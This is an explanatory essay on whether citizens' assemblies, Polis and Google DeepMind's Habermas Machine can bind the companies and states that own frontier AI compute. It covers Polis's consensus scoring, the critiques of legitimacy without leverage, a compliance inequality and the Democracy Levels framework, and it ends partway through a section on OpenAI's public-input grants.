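# Can civic deliberation tools constrain those who control frontier AI compute?

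## What do civic deliberation tools do, and who controls frontier compute?

Civic deliberation tools are software and procedures that gather many people's views on a public question and identify positions those people can share. Ancient Athenians used a device called the kleroterion to choose citizens for public duty by lot, and modern citizens' assemblies still select their members by lottery. The newer tools are web applications and language models that can take in thousands of opinions. Governments have used them to consult the public on matters from climate policy to taxi regulation, and AI companies have begun to use them to ask how AI systems should behave.

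Training and running the most capable AI models takes vast amounts of chips, data centres and electricity, and a handful of companies and states own most of them. People who build and study deliberation tools disagree about whether a public deliberation can make those owners do something they don't want to do. The tools that come up most often in this dispute are the citizens' assembly, Polis and the Habermas Machine.

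### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to mirror the population and make recommendations on an issue. Organisers usually invite a large random sample of households, then draw the members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. This second stage is needed because people willing to give up several weekends to public policy are not typical of the population. Members question experts and advocates, talk in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations, which go to the authority that commissioned the assembly.

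The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, keeps a database of such processes. OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* counts 733 cases from 34 countries between 1979 and 2023. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *OECD Deliberative Democracy Database (2023)*, each process must involve at least one full day of meetings, use a randomly selected and stratified group, and be commissioned by a public authority. The 733 cases therefore offer limited evidence about AI, because companies that own data centres usually haven't asked for such a process.

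Even a willing government can fail to act on an assembly's recommendations. OECD's *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* (2021) describes one-off assemblies as often dependent on political will. The usual remedy is a permanent body with a place in a parliament or council. The number of these bodies grew from 22 to 41 between 2020 and 2023, most of them local or regional.

Assemblies are also slow and expensive, and they work only with groups small enough to talk. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma in which a process can hope to combine two of equal voice, mass participation and careful thought, but struggles to deliver all three. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the Habermas Machine, uses the trilemma to explain the appeal of digital tools, which try to recover the mass participation that assemblies give up.

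### Polis

Polis is an open-source web application that dates from 2012 and became widely known after civic technologists in Taiwan used it to consult the public on Uber. The organiser, or convener, posts a question and a starter set of short statements. Participants see one statement at a time and press agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements, which the software shows to others either immediately or after the convener approves them. Participants cannot reply to each other. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) write in *Polis* that this is deliberate, because it makes it harder for one person to drag a conversation off topic.

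Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Few people vote on everything, so Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It drops participants who cast fewer than seven votes. It then uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people differ most, to place each participant on a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike are close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that gives the most compact and best-separated clusters. The grouping uses only the votes, not age, party or income.

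Polis then scores each statement by how well it does in every group. For each group the software computes

(1 + number who agreed) ÷ (2 + number who voted)

and multiplies the results together. The fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group would agree. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and they stop a handful of early votes from producing a score of zero or one. Small and colleagues call the product group-aware consensus.

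Suppose a conversation has one group of 100 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in group of 100 | Agree in group of 20 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 70 | 14 | 84 of 120 (70%) | 71/102 × 15/22 = 0.47 |
| Statement B | 90 | 2 | 92 of 120 (77%) | 91/102 × 3/22 = 0.12 |

Statement B has more supporters and would win a simple vote, but it scores about a quarter as much as A because the smaller group rejects it. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that the score is meant to let a single small group united against a statement keep its score low, even if every other group supports it unanimously. With these group sizes, if all 20 people in the small group voted against a statement and all 100 in the large one voted for it, the score would be under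 0.05.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports a Polis conversation about how chatbots should behave. Its 275 statements scored between 0.04 and 0.96, with an average of 0.64. Scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not directly comparable, because each extra group multiplies the score by another fraction below one. For example, 70% agreement in each of three groups gives a score of only about 0.34.

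The score depends on how the software groups voters. If it had treated the 120 people above as one group, A would score 0.70 and B 0.76, and the ranking would flip. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the measure can vary significantly with the choice of groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected the full voting records of 119 real Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. Of the 114 with a recorded group count, 85 had two groups. The software cannot report fewer than two, so a public with no real divide would still come out as divided. When Gelauff re-ran the grouping on the final votes, the number of groups matched the recorded number in 70 of 112 conversations. He could not recover the reported groups themselves from the exported data, mainly because Polis updates its groups continuously and starts each update from the previous one, so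 the result depends on the order in which votes arrived. He does not claim that his recomputed groups are better, but he advises conveners to redo the analysis once voting has closed.

Grossi (2026) argues in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that filling the empty cells with averages attributes to participants attitudes they never expressed, which is awkward for a tool with democratic ambitions. He also notes that clustering can put some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

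Conveners have more influence than the Polis interface suggests. Small and colleagues say that Polis aims to shift agenda-setting power from conveners to participants. In Gelauff's data, conveners wrote a median of 23 opening statements and rejected about 45% of participants' statements overall, although the rate in a typical conversation was well below that. The median first session lasted about four minutes and contained 28 votes. Only about 8.5% of participants are known to have come back, though weak login systems may hide some returns. A Polis result is therefore useful for showing where a self-selected crowd agrees, but each participant does much less thinking than an assembly member does.

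### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, is meant to produce something closer to a negotiated text. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people who reason together under fair conditions can reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a mediator that deals with each person privately, then proposes wording that the whole group might endorse.

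In a typical session, about five people each spend up to five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many candidate group statements; *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* gives 32 as an example. A second model, trained on earlier participants' ratings, predicts how each person would rank the candidates. The system then uses these predictions to simulate a ranked-choice election, with a counting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The participants rank the leading candidates themselves, write critiques of the winner, and rank revised statements. One question takes about 15 minutes.

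The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The main comparison with human mediators used 75 groups of six. One member of each group, an amateur mediator with some training and a cash incentive, wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a clear but modest difference. The machine's statements were longer, about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

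Groups were less divided after the sessions. The gap between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other widened by about eight percentage points on average, meaning that groups moved towards a common side. In one cohort, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. A further 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such movement, which suggests that the mediation caused the shift. Most participants still reported no change of mind in any given round. The first drafts weighted minority opinions in proportion to their numbers (29%), and the revised drafts gave them somewhat more weight (36%).

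Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that organises lotteries for assemblies, recruited them to match the UK population. Over three weekly one-hour sessions, the groups discussed the same nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them, including prison numbers and asylum policy, but did not move on Brexit. Unlike a normal assembly, the exercise included no expert evidence. The researchers acknowledge this, and also note that the system does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement, and that they tested it only in small groups.

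*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment, also from Google DeepMind, in which 879 people in groups of three divided a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities, with five minutes of live text chat per round. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, either in a comparison of three models or in a comparison of two facilitation styles with no facilitation. Participants still preferred having a facilitator and said that it made the discussion more inclusive, although transcripts showed that participation stayed about as unequal as before. The facilitators also shifted the money going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. The Habermas Machine drafts statements from private submissions and does not chat, so this experiment does not replicate it. The results are still evidence against assuming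 that AI mediation in general produces agreement, and they show that participants can trust a process that is influencing their decisions.

Cohen and Kugelberg had already raised a related worry about trust in a letter to *Science* criticizing the original study. According to MINT's short notice of the letter, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the mediator because they misunderstood its design choices, such as the ranking method, and took it to be objective.

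Other critics object to the goal. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overvalues agreement, confines each participant to a private exchange with a machine, and reduces people to suppliers and raters of opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar argument by Volpe, who holds that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated some of this, arguing that a group statement can record a settled disagreement and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it. That seems right, but a system that selects drafts by predicted endorsement will tend to favour wording that offends nobody.

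### Who owns the machines

Frontier compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run the most capable AI models. Power capacity is a convenient measure of it because chips of a given generation draw a roughly known amount of power. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating site in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. The site belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

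Few organisations can pay for buildings on this scale. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, totalled the four firms' planned capital spending after their first-quarter results and found a 77% rise from $410 billion the year before. Some of that money goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but the total is already out of date because Fortune (2026), in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, reported a higher figure for Amazon in July.

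Shares by country are harder to estimate because many owners do not disclose what they have. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of 500 large AI systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China had about 15%. Companies owned 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019. These figures are rough, because the dataset covers only a minority of the world's capacity and new construction since then will have changed them. An even smaller group of firms designs and makes the advanced chips.

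The company that owns compute is not always the one that decides how to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable models, rent much of their capacity from larger cloud companies, so a public decision about a model might have to bind the developer, the owner of the data centre, or both. Alphabet, one of the four big spenders, also owns Google DeepMind, which built the Habermas Machine, a deliberation tool.

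### Legitimacy, leverage and binding hooks

Suppose the tenants of an apartment block want their landlord to replace a failing boiler before he repaints the stairwell. They invite every household to a meeting, hear from a heating engineer, and vote 40 to 6 for the boiler. Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that a decision came from a process entitled to make it, so the tenants' decision has legitimacy if the residents accept that the meeting was the proper way to settle the matter. The landlord can still paint the stairwell first, even if he agrees that the meeting was fair.

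Leverage is the ability to penalize someone, or to withhold something they need, if they ignore a decision. The tenants have some if they can lawfully withhold rent, or if there are enough empty flats nearby for them to move out. Leverage does not depend on legitimacy. For example, the bank that holds the landlord's mortgage has plenty of leverage but no claim to speak for the tenants.

A binding hook is a legal, contractual or technical device that attaches a consequence to ignoring the result of a public process. In the apartment block, it might be a lease clause that cuts the rent by a tenth for every month in which the landlord fails to make a repair that the tenants' meeting has voted for. The tenants then do not have to organise a rent strike each time, and the landlord knows before the meeting what ignoring its vote would cost.

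An assembly's report, a Polis map and a Habermas Machine statement correspond to the vote at the tenants' meeting. Each is evidence, of varying quality, about what a group of people can accept. Small and colleagues themselves quote an earlier assessment of Polis, according to which the key difficulty would be "making the case for opinions generated here to become policy and legislation". That assessment was about governments, which at least answer to voters. It is harder to see what would make a company or state act on the result if it owns frontier compute, has promised nothing and expects to lose money or advantage by complying.

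## Why do critics say these tools give legitimacy without leverage?

Few critics of AI consultations dispute that the tools can find agreement. They object to what happens afterwards. A company that asks people how its chatbot should behave can tell everyone else that the public had a say, while keeping every option it had before. Their case rests on four claims:

1. The company chooses the questions and leaves out those that bear most on its profits.
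2. A group that resembles the public can report what the public thinks, but the public has not appointed it to decide anything.
3. No law or ownership right obliges the company to follow the result.
4. The official record of a consultation tends to lose the objections that would most restrict the organisation running it.

If all four claims are true, the company gains legitimacy without giving the public any leverage. The evidence is stronger for some claims than for others, and a reader can accept some without accepting the rest.

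### Who picks the questions?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argued in 2025 that many people who talk about AI and democracy want democracy without politics. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell writes that real democracies consist of groups struggling over power and resources, and that the most one can hope for is that democratic rules keep the struggle peaceful and produce some fair outcomes. The model that AI companies favour replaces this struggle with a courteous discussion among randomly selected people. It leaves out parties, unions and movements, which make up most of the organisations that can impose consequences on a powerful body for ignoring the public.

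Farrell's main example is OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in democratic decision-making, which covered how a chatbot should treat public figures but left out who decides on new releases and who gets the money.

In *The Algorithmic Hand*, Peixoto (2025) describes a similar pattern among sponsors of public deliberation generally, suggesting that institutions embrace it more readily the less it threatens to redistribute power. Companies spend billions a year on lobbying and public relations, yet it is hard to imagine them paying for a citizens' assembly on drug prices or banking rules. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) cites interviews with AI practitioners which suggest that commercial labs tend to run quick, narrow consultations and seldom involve the public in deciding what to build. This evidence doesn't include a count of the topics companies have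 opened to the public and those they have kept closed, but companies have a clear incentive to keep closed the topics that threaten their power.

Farrell does not blame the pattern on bad faith. He says many sincere people work on these projects, but they have to fight for resources inside their companies because the work adds nothing visible to profits. He expects those fights to get harder as projects move from collecting opinions towards sharing control.

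### Resembling the public and acting for it

Farrell takes the second claim from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose book *The Concept of Representation* distinguished several meanings of representation. In one of these, an assembly represents a nation by resembling it, with the same mix of people, much as a map represents a landscape. Pitkin observed that resemblance only supplies information. It gives the assembly no authority to commit other people to anything and no duty to answer to them later.

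A member of parliament has both legitimacy and leverage. Her vote helps make law, and voters choose her and can remove her. A thousand people whom a survey firm recruits to advise an AI company have no such tie to anyone outside the group. Farrell points out that the group has probably dispersed before the public finds out what it decided, so people who dislike the decision have nobody to complain to.

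Better sampling cannot answer this objection, because Pitkin's point holds even for a perfect sample. A citizens' assembly is in a stronger position when a parliament calls it, because the parliament has its own authority and can turn the recommendations into law, while an AI company has no public mandate to give the assembly.

Legitimacy depends on acceptance by people who didn't take part, as Peixoto stresses, and most people have probably never heard of any particular AI consultation. A company may therefore gain less legitimacy from one than critics fear. The critics argue mainly from theory and examples, and don't measure whether consultations make the public more willing to accept what a company does.

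### Participation without teeth

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) develop the third claim most fully in *Beyond Participatory AI*. Suppose a developer invites patients to help design a diagnostic tool. The developer can choose which patients to invite, drop them at any point and decide which of their suggestions count. Even if it behaves well, the patients depend on its goodwill. Political philosophers call this kind of dependence domination. A common example is a kind dictator, whose subjects live comfortably but have no guarantee that the comfort will last. Maas and Moreno Inglés admit that the comparison may seem extreme, but they think voluntary consultation has the same fault in a milder form and say it lacks "teeth".

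Competition makes this problem harder to fix. Critics note that voluntary ethics codes have a poor record, partly because each company does better by staying out, even when all of them would gain if everyone joined. A company that agrees to be bound by the public's decisions faces the same disadvantage if its rivals do not.

Maas and Moreno Inglés also argue that a developer has power over other people because it owns what production requires, and they cite several analyses that single out computing power as the key asset. Large technology companies were already extending their reach through investment in 2023, when their deals made up two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised. Inviting people to comment on a design doesn't change who owns these assets, and often the people invited can't even decide that the system shouldn't be built.

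Their legal remedy is to require an independent participant in the design process, either a person or a body, trained in this work. The participant would advise on whom to include and check that the developer took account of what those people said. The developer would have to disclose the input and show how it was used, and the people consulted could contest that account. On ownership, Maas and Moreno Inglés point to cooperatives and layered forms of public ownership, though they concede that nobody has a clear roadmap for these.

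The legal remedy would require a company to listen and explain itself, but not to give way, so it is weaker than its name suggests. *Beyond the Façade* (van Geuns, 2025) calls for much stronger measures: public oversight boards with a veto, audits with the legal force to shut down a discriminatory system, and a right for affected communities to halt a deployment. It also proposes judging a consultation by whether it shifted any decision-making authority, whereas organisers now tend to report how many people they consulted.

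### Older roots

Sherry Arnstein drew the distinction between being heard and having power in 1969, during American conflicts over urban renewal and civil rights. Her "ladder of citizen participation" ranks processes by how much control they give citizens. At the bottom, officials educate or manipulate residents into supporting a plan. On the middle rungs, officials inform and consult residents, which Arnstein called tokenism because residents cannot ensure that anyone acts on their views. On the top rungs, residents share decisions with officials, take over some of them, or run the whole programme.

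The quality of the discussion does not affect a process's place on the ladder. Ten weekends of careful deliberation belong on a middle rung if the sponsor can ignore the outcome, below a crude but binding show of hands, which belongs near the top. Most of the work on Polis and the Habermas Machine has gone into improving the discussion.

Archon Fung and Erik Olin Wright, who studied participatory government, later used the term countervailing power for organised strength that offsets the advantages of the stronger party. They argued that without it, cooperative processes are likely to favour those who are already powerful. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, find the same idea in the origins of participatory design, the practice of involving users in making technology, which began in Scandinavia as a labour movement project. UTOPIA, one of its best-known efforts in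 the 1980s, produced a legal agreement backed by trade union authority, so the employer could be held to it. Designers in North America later adopted participatory design workshops without union involvement.

### What the record leaves out

Pandey and Saxena argue that consultations keep failing to shift power, despite decades of criticism, because of what they call the legibility trap. The idea draws on the political scientist James Scott, who described how states simplify society into categories that officials can count and administer. An agency can account only for the participation it has documented, so it decides in advance what to record, such as the number of meetings, attendance figures and coded comments. These categories can accommodate a request to store data securely, but usually not a demand that the agency abandon the system. Pandey and Saxena read 22 documents about three American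 public programmes in child welfare and policing, and concluded that the demands that would have constrained the agencies most were missing from the official records.

If these critics are right, a legal duty to consult will not be enough, because an inspector would check compliance using the same kind of document. They found that one of the three programmes partly avoided this problem. It had a power of refusal written into law before any consultation began, a review body outside the agency, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reviews.

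This is the least secure of the four claims. The evidence comes from public agencies in one country, and Pandey and Saxena chose the cases for their differences and interpreted the texts themselves. They say that a single well-designed process that produced real accountability without outside legal authority would refute them, and that they found none in the literature they reviewed. One of their cases is also awkward for them, because the record did include public opposition and the elected council voted the other way. They interpret this as officials recasting a demand to abandon the technology as one preference among several. A simpler reading is that the council heard the objection and rejected it, in which case the opponents lacked votes and better records would not have helped.

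Polis has a version of the trap in its design, because the convener's question fixes the subject. A conversation about how a chatbot should behave already assumes that there will be a chatbot. A participant can still submit a statement that the company should not release it, but Gelauff's data showed that conveners reject many submitted statements. A sponsor therefore has ample room to remove unwelcome ones, although the data don't show that sponsors do so.

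### When does defiance pay?

A short inequality makes the argument about leverage easier to test. An actor obeys a decision when

C < p × S + L

Here C is the cost of obeying, p is the probability that someone enforces the decision, S is the size of the sanction, and L is everything else the actor loses by defying it, such as customers, staff, investors or political goodwill. The product p × S is the expected penalty. Economists have analysed lawbreaking in roughly this way since Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment, which treats offenders as weighing the gain from an offence against the punishment and the chance of receiving it.

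The inequality, called the compliance condition here, simplifies by treating a company as one person who knows all four numbers and doesn't mind risk, and by leaving out everyone who obeys a rule because they think they should. It still shows which quantities a public process would have to change.

Suppose a citizens' assembly recommends that a firm hold back a new model for a year of testing, which would cost the firm $4 billion. Legislators turn the recommendation into a rule with a $1.5 billion fine, and the firm's lawyers estimate a 50% chance that it will be enforced. The expected penalty is 0.5 × $1.5 billion = $0.75 billion. Defying the rule therefore costs less than complying unless defiance causes other losses of more than $4 billion − $0.75 billion = $3.25 billion. The table shows different rules with the cost of the delay kept the same.

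| Rule | Expected penalty (p × S) | Other losses (L) needed to make the firm obey |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only, no sanction | 0 | more than $4bn |
| $1.5bn fine, enforced half the time | $0.75bn | more than $3.25bn |
| $1.5bn fine, always enforced | $1.5bn | more than $2.5bn |
| $8bn fine, enforced half the time | $4bn | any loss at all |

A company's own consultation belongs in the top row, where only L matters. In the third row, a small fine fails to constrain the firm even when enforcement is certain, because the firm can treat the fine as a fee for going ahead.

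The cost of obeying also depends on what rivals do. Much of the $4 billion might be business the firm expects to lose to competitors while it waits. If the rule made every competitor wait too, and the firm's cost fell to $0.7 billion, the original fine alone would be just enough. Such a rule would avoid the trap that Maas and Moreno Inglés describe in voluntary codes, but it would have to cover the whole market.

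Withholding something the firm needs works differently from a fine. Suppose the project is worth $9 billion to the firm, and the only available electricity supplier refuses to connect it until the firm agrees to the delay. Defiance now costs the firm $9 billion, more than twice the cost of waiting. Nobody has to detect an offence, prove it in court or collect money. The loss grows with the project's value, whereas legislators have to guess in advance how large a fine needs to be. A firm that appeals against a fine can also often continue the project in the meantime, while a firm without electricity has to wait for the result.

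This kind of leverage weakens as the firm's alternatives improve. If the firm can install its own generators for an extra $3 billion, it will buy them rather than accept a delay that costs $4 billion. Refusing to supply power for training also achieves nothing once the firm has trained the model. And the supplier loses a large customer by refusing, so the firm may doubt that the supplier will hold out.

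### Does public agreement change the sum?

Defenders of deliberation tools think the critics underrate what agreement can do. In *Plurality*, Weyl, an economist, and Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, look for a path between techno-libertarianism and centralised control of AI. In a passage reprinted in New Public's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy*, they say that technology and democracy could be allies and that large-scale digital democracy is only beginning.

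Puja Ohlhaver, a Harvard researcher, gave a more concrete defence on a 2025 conference panel, which The UnPopulist transcribed as *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*. She credited Polis with helping Taiwan settle disputes over same-sex marriage and Uber. In the Uber case, she said, the process became a form of collective bargaining for taxi drivers who had little leverage on their own. More generally, she argued that such tools help lawmakers find common ground quickly, in language that doesn't provoke either side.

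Her argument is mainly about S. If a Polis map shows legislators which wording every camp will accept, passing a law becomes less risky for them, and the expected penalty for defiance can rise substantially above zero. This seems the strongest of the replies, but it depends on legislators who have the power to act and want to use it. When the panel's moderator, Mike Masnick, recalled that Taiwan's parliament had agreed beforehand to abide by the results, Ohlhaver said she didn't think it had.

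Peixoto points out that in the United States, background checks for all gun buyers and the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, have broad support across party lines, but political action on both has stalled. He attributes this to legislatures responding more to wealthy interests than to majorities. Legislators already knew from opinion polls what most voters want, so a better map of public opinion would add little.

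Peixoto is more hopeful about L. He argues that, other things being equal, ignoring a deliberation should do more political damage the more people take part in it. That is plausible for politicians who face elections. Public anger affects companies mainly through sales, hiring and investment, and Cohen and Suzor report that technology companies are more attentive to groups that bring in a lot of revenue. In the example above, if a million people joined the deliberation and the firm ignored them, they would each have to cost it more than $3,250 before it changed course. A customer who cancelled a $20-a-month subscription in protest would take over 13 years to cost the firm that much.

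Leverage can be decisive when the people who hold it object to a decision. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then gave in after employees threatened to resign and investors pressed for his return. In Cohen and Suzor's account, the board had formal authority but lost to people who could withdraw their work and money. This leverage did not come from any public process, and employees may lose some of it if AI systems take over more of their work.

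The case for an effect on p is weak. A regulator might enforce a rule more boldly if it believed the public supported it, but none of these defenders offers evidence of that. Lasting organisations can raise the chance of enforcement by watching a company, collecting complaints and going to court, which a sample of citizens cannot do after its members have gone home.

Deliberation might also lower C by finding a version of a demand that the company would accept. The public would then get compliance, but on terms that may or may not serve it well. Ohlhaver goes further and argues that the head of a company like Facebook would gain by sharing control, because his personal dominance drives people to other platforms and limits growth. When Masnick asked whether Mark Zuckerberg thinks that, she replied, "Well, [he] should." If she were right, owners would share control once they understood their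 own interests better, and no one would need leverage over them.

Advocates also expect the tools to build coalitions. Saffron Huang, an Anthropic researcher who co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, noted on the same panel that the opinion groups in a Polis conversation can reveal alliances that age or race would hide. But she said the important question was "connecting it to power". Her organisation has looked for bodies with important decisions to make and tried to convince them to use the tool, which works only if they are open to persuasion. Masnick observed that Polis had existed for about a decade without wide use, and that most people in power have an incentive not to adopt it.

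Peixoto proposes combining deliberation with organising. Once a large deliberation has produced a demand, he suggests, software could identify the legislators most open to pressure, show volunteers that others are doing their share, and propose alliances between groups that rarely meet. He acknowledges that none of this exists at scale and that richer opponents would probably adopt similar tools sooner and use them better. He thinks the tools can strengthen a movement but cannot create one. He calls the underlying difficulty the "bootstrap problem", meaning that redistributing power often requires already having it.

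### Are existing institutions enough?

Johannes Himmelreich's 2022 paper *Against "Democratizing AI"*, as summarised by Maas and Moreno Inglés, argues against participatory AI. Himmelreich favours deliberation in AI governance, but he denies that more participation is always better and would rather repair existing democratic institutions. Participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. It can be justified where an institution coerces people, shapes their lives pervasively or draws them into a shared system of cooperation. He argues that AI does none of these things in a new way. A court or welfare office that uses an algorithm was already coercive, and the pervasive effects come from the society around the technology.

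Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is costly and that not everyone can take part in every decision. But they reject his account of coercion, arguing that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI because hospitals, banks and courts now depend on it, even if they can avoid a particular application. They also argue that a system's effects cannot be separated from the society around it, because developers build choices into the system, such as what counts as fair treatment, and the system then spreads those choices.

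The reply on coercion uses the word very broadly. People can't opt out of electricity or banking either, yet most countries govern those industries through ordinary regulators and courts, without special participatory bodies. The point about design choices is stronger, because those choices are a kind of rule-making that no legislature has approved. Himmelreich's view depends on existing institutions being able and willing to act, which Peixoto's American cases put in doubt. The two sides agree about leverage more than they seem to, because both expect it to come from law.

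### The power to contest decisions

Cohen and Suzor don't treat agreement as the goal because, they argue, people disagree about what the public interest requires, and a consultation that ends in consensus can hide whom it left out. They say the public also needs a standing ability to challenge a company's decisions after it has made them, and they name three requirements for this.

People need to be able to organise, but most existing remedies serve individuals, who can appeal against the removal of a post or ask a human to review an automated decision. Groups have fewer options. A class action needs a recognised legal wrong and often a concrete injury, so it works poorly against new or future harms, and lawyers have little reason to take a case when the damages are small. Cohen and Suzor want groups to take part in writing the rules, and to gain that right by meeting published criteria,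 so that a company can't just invite the groups it likes.

Power must be divided among actors who can check one another, such as auditors, safety staff or an ethics board inside a company and large customers outside it. Such checks fail if the company can dismiss the people who perform them. Google dismantled its AI ethics board after employees challenged some of the appointments, and Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after a change of owner. Cohen and Suzor suggest legally required posts, appointments by independent committees, and whistleblower protection.

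The remaining requirement is independent information, since people can't challenge a decision they know nothing about. Cohen and Suzor want outside groups to have several ways to get the facts, including taking part in audits and impact assessments.

Their best example is robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage prompted by a whistleblower, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation and several Senate inquiries together helped expose its errors and illegality, and a Royal Commission followed. But the government had broken its own country's law, and Australian courts and the Senate had authority over it. The owner of a frontier data centre may be breaking no law. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that wider access to the courts will achieve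 little until the law sets limits on AI that a judge can apply.

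## What happened when AI companies consulted the public or tried to bind themselves?

A company can choose to give up some authority over its models even where no law limits what it does with them. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, according to a notice in The Living Library of a study by Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr. Most of these projects collected advice, but in a few cases companies set up votes, boards or trusts that were supposed to constrain them.

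### The Democracy Levels

In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues published a scale for how much decision-making power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. They based it on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes in steps from the driver to the machine. On their scale, power passes from a "unilateral authority", meaning anyone who can decide alone within some area, to a process such as an election or a citizens' assembly. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

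| Level | Role of the democratic process | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes the rules |
| L1 | Informs the company | An assembly makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it wishes |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision that takes effect by default | The company adopts the assembly's rules unless it amends or vetoes them under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
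| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the rules unless they prove infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | An agreed event, such as a new model launch, triggers a binding process |
| L5 | Controls its own procedures | Democratic bodies that check one another decide when and how such processes run |

The step from L1 to L2 may be the hardest for a company, because from L2 onward it must decide what counts as a good reason to refuse before it sees the result.

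A company can be at different levels for different areas of decision. Ovadya and colleagues imagine one at L2 for releasing new models and at L4 for the document that describes how its models should behave. A company could also reach L4 on a chatbot's manners and stay at L0 on everything that affects its profits, so a high level doesn't show that the decision is important. The framework deliberately doesn't specify which decisions a company should hand over, but Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for doing so is stronger when a decision affects outsiders who can't reasonably avoid it. Their example is setting the safety thresholds for releasing a model.

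A company that wants to move up needs a process that is representative, well informed and hard to manipulate. The public has to know about the process and accept it, and watchdogs have to be able to follow what happens to the results. The company also needs the technical and legal means to hold itself to the outcome, which the framework calls the ability to bind. This is separate from commitment. If a chief executive publicly promises to follow an assembly's decision but the board can drop the promise, the company has made a commitment without binding itself.

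Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the levels too fast, since an organisation could end up bound to a badly made decision. If an organised minority floods an online consultation, an L3 company has to carry out a result that an L1 company could ignore. In their assessment of the Habermas Machine, they note that its statements are not ready to implement and that someone might gain extra influence by submitting an extreme opinion. The warning is sensible, but a reluctant company can also use it to stay at L1 indefinitely, because the company decides when the process is ready. To counter this, the framework includes a standard questionnaire that outside groups can also fill in.

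They argue that government regulation is crucial but insufficient, because companies know more about their systems and can act faster than legislators, some governments are undemocratic, and AI companies operate across borders. They add that companies could test new democratic procedures before governments adopt them.

The point about speed works well for chatbot behaviour, which can change every few weeks, but it doesn't explain why a company would bind itself on something costly. On that question, the paper argues that democratic processes would cost companies substantially less than complying with regulation, undergoing a forced break-up or losing public trust. Governments impose two of those three costs, so the argument works best where regulation is a real threat. The argument also comes from interested parties. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that promote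 or supply democratic processes, and two worked for Meta, whose consultations the paper calls promising.

### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) offered ten $100,000 grants to teams that would each build a prototype democratic process and test it with at least 500 people. Teams could choose from a list of questions, such as whether an AI assistant should offer emotional support or how an image generator should depict "a CEO". OpenAI said the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions" and called them a complement to government regulation.

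OpenAI's announcement contains a partial answer to Farrell's complaint that the questions avoided money and power. The company wanted questions about model behaviour because it could change a model to match the public's answer and compare the two versions. It accepted that a democratic process could also cover economic impact and the distribution of benefits. But it added that improving the process mattered more than the answers, which makes the programme closer to research funding than to a consultation.

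In a transcript published by PDIS, the Taiwanese digital innovation office, Audrey Tang described a separate assembly held with OpenAI in June of the same year, at which 1,000 American participants helped set the agenda for an online deliberation. OpenAI published a report in response.

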